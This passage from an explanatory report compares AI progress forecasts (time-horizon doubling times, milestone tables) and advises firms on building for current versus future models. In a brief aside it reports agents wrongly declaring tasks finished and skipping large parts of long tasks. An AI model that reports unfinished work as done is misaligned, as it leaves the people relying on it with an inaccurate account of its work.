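| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

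Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of expectations, but progress in logistics was only about on schedule. Logistics tasks such as planning a party are closer to ordinary office work than olympiad problems are. A firm that had used the progress in mathematics to predict when AI could arrange its staff travel would have been too optimistic.

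#### Greenblatt's doubling time

Greenblatt's forecast was too low on METR's original tasks but close on the revised ones. Greenblatt expected the time horizon to double every 170 days for about two years. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025, so the forecast for the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November would be 214 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is 35% more. On the revised tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, so the November forecast would be 334. METR measured 320 for Opus 4.5, which is 4% less.

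Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. The forecast for it on the revised tasks would be 7.5 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours, but its interval is wide enough to include the forecast.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt reports that both models were well above expectations, based on benchmarks and other evidence, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025. Greenblatt had expected a two-week horizon around the start of 2028. If the horizon doubled every 110 days from the same starting point, it would reach two weeks in February 2027.

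Greenblatt made a bigger mistake about software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, expecting AI's horizon on them to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt now thinks it is around 20 times as long and possibly more than 100. In Greenblatt's own tests, agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on large software projects after an hour or two of human guidance. They could write tests for their own code and keep fixing it until the tests passed. The code quality was low, and the agents tended to decide too early that they had finished.

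#### Forecasts of distant milestones

Forecasts of more distant events have changed a lot in both directions. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029. He lowered the estimate to 15% in August 2025, then raised it to just under 30% by spring 2026.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records a similar change. Over three months, one of the group's forecasters moved their median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This was partly because the group had switched to METR's revised time horizons, a change in measurement.

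The growth rate may also have changed. METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. If so, a trend fitted to earlier years would underestimate the current pace.

Even with a steady trend, a small error in the doubling time leads to larger forecast errors further ahead. METR's January 2026 interval for the doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days. Over six months, the fastest rate in that range gives a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the slowest. Over a year it is 2.2 times as long, and over two years almost 5 times. ErnestScribbler found that the starting level is uncertain too.

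A firm can reasonably use the trend to plan for the next two or three releases. For a two-year plan, it would do better to work out what happens at both ends of the forecast range and to recheck the forecast after each major release.

### The next model or the current one

People who build products with AI disagree about how much to rely on future models. Some advise designing for the next model. They argue that a product that almost works today will probably work by the time it is ready to sell, and that elaborate software to make up for the current model's weaknesses will soon be useless.

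Greenblatt's experience somewhat supports this view. He found Claude Opus 4.5 a little too reluctant to use computing resources and Opus 4.6 too willing. A firm that had told Opus 4.5 to use more would have made Opus 4.6's fault worse by keeping that instruction. Software from the provider may not last either. OpenAI gave less than six months' notice that it would shut down Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, on November 30, 2026.

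Others advise building only what works now. A firm can test today's model on its own invoices, but not one that hasn't been released. The next model may improve at something else. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly below GPT-5 on the ECI. A product that almost works can also stay that way for a long time if the model lacks reliability or judgment. Greenblatt thinks judgment is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general skills, perhaps because it depends more on pre-training, where progress is two to three times slower than overall.

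Greenblatt's work also supports this side. Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a long task, but Greenblatt got much more out of it with better instructions and software that coordinated several agents. Someone waiting for a more thorough model would have gone without those results. After these improvements, the main obstacle was the model's poor judgment, which better software could only partly make up for.

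A firm can reasonably plan on the next model being better at tasks where a program can check the result, because AI has most often beaten forecasts on those tasks. For work that needs judgment or a lot of interaction with other people, the firm has more reason to design around what current models can do and keep a person involved.

Either way, the firm should favor work that will be useful with any model, such as cleaning up supplier records, writing clear rules about what counts as an error and collecting a set of invoices with known answers. Instructions that correct one model's quirks may be useful only until the next release. The firm can also keep the invoices that today's model gets wrong and test each new model on them. When a model gets enough of them right, the firm can hand that part of the work over to it, regardless of the doubling time.
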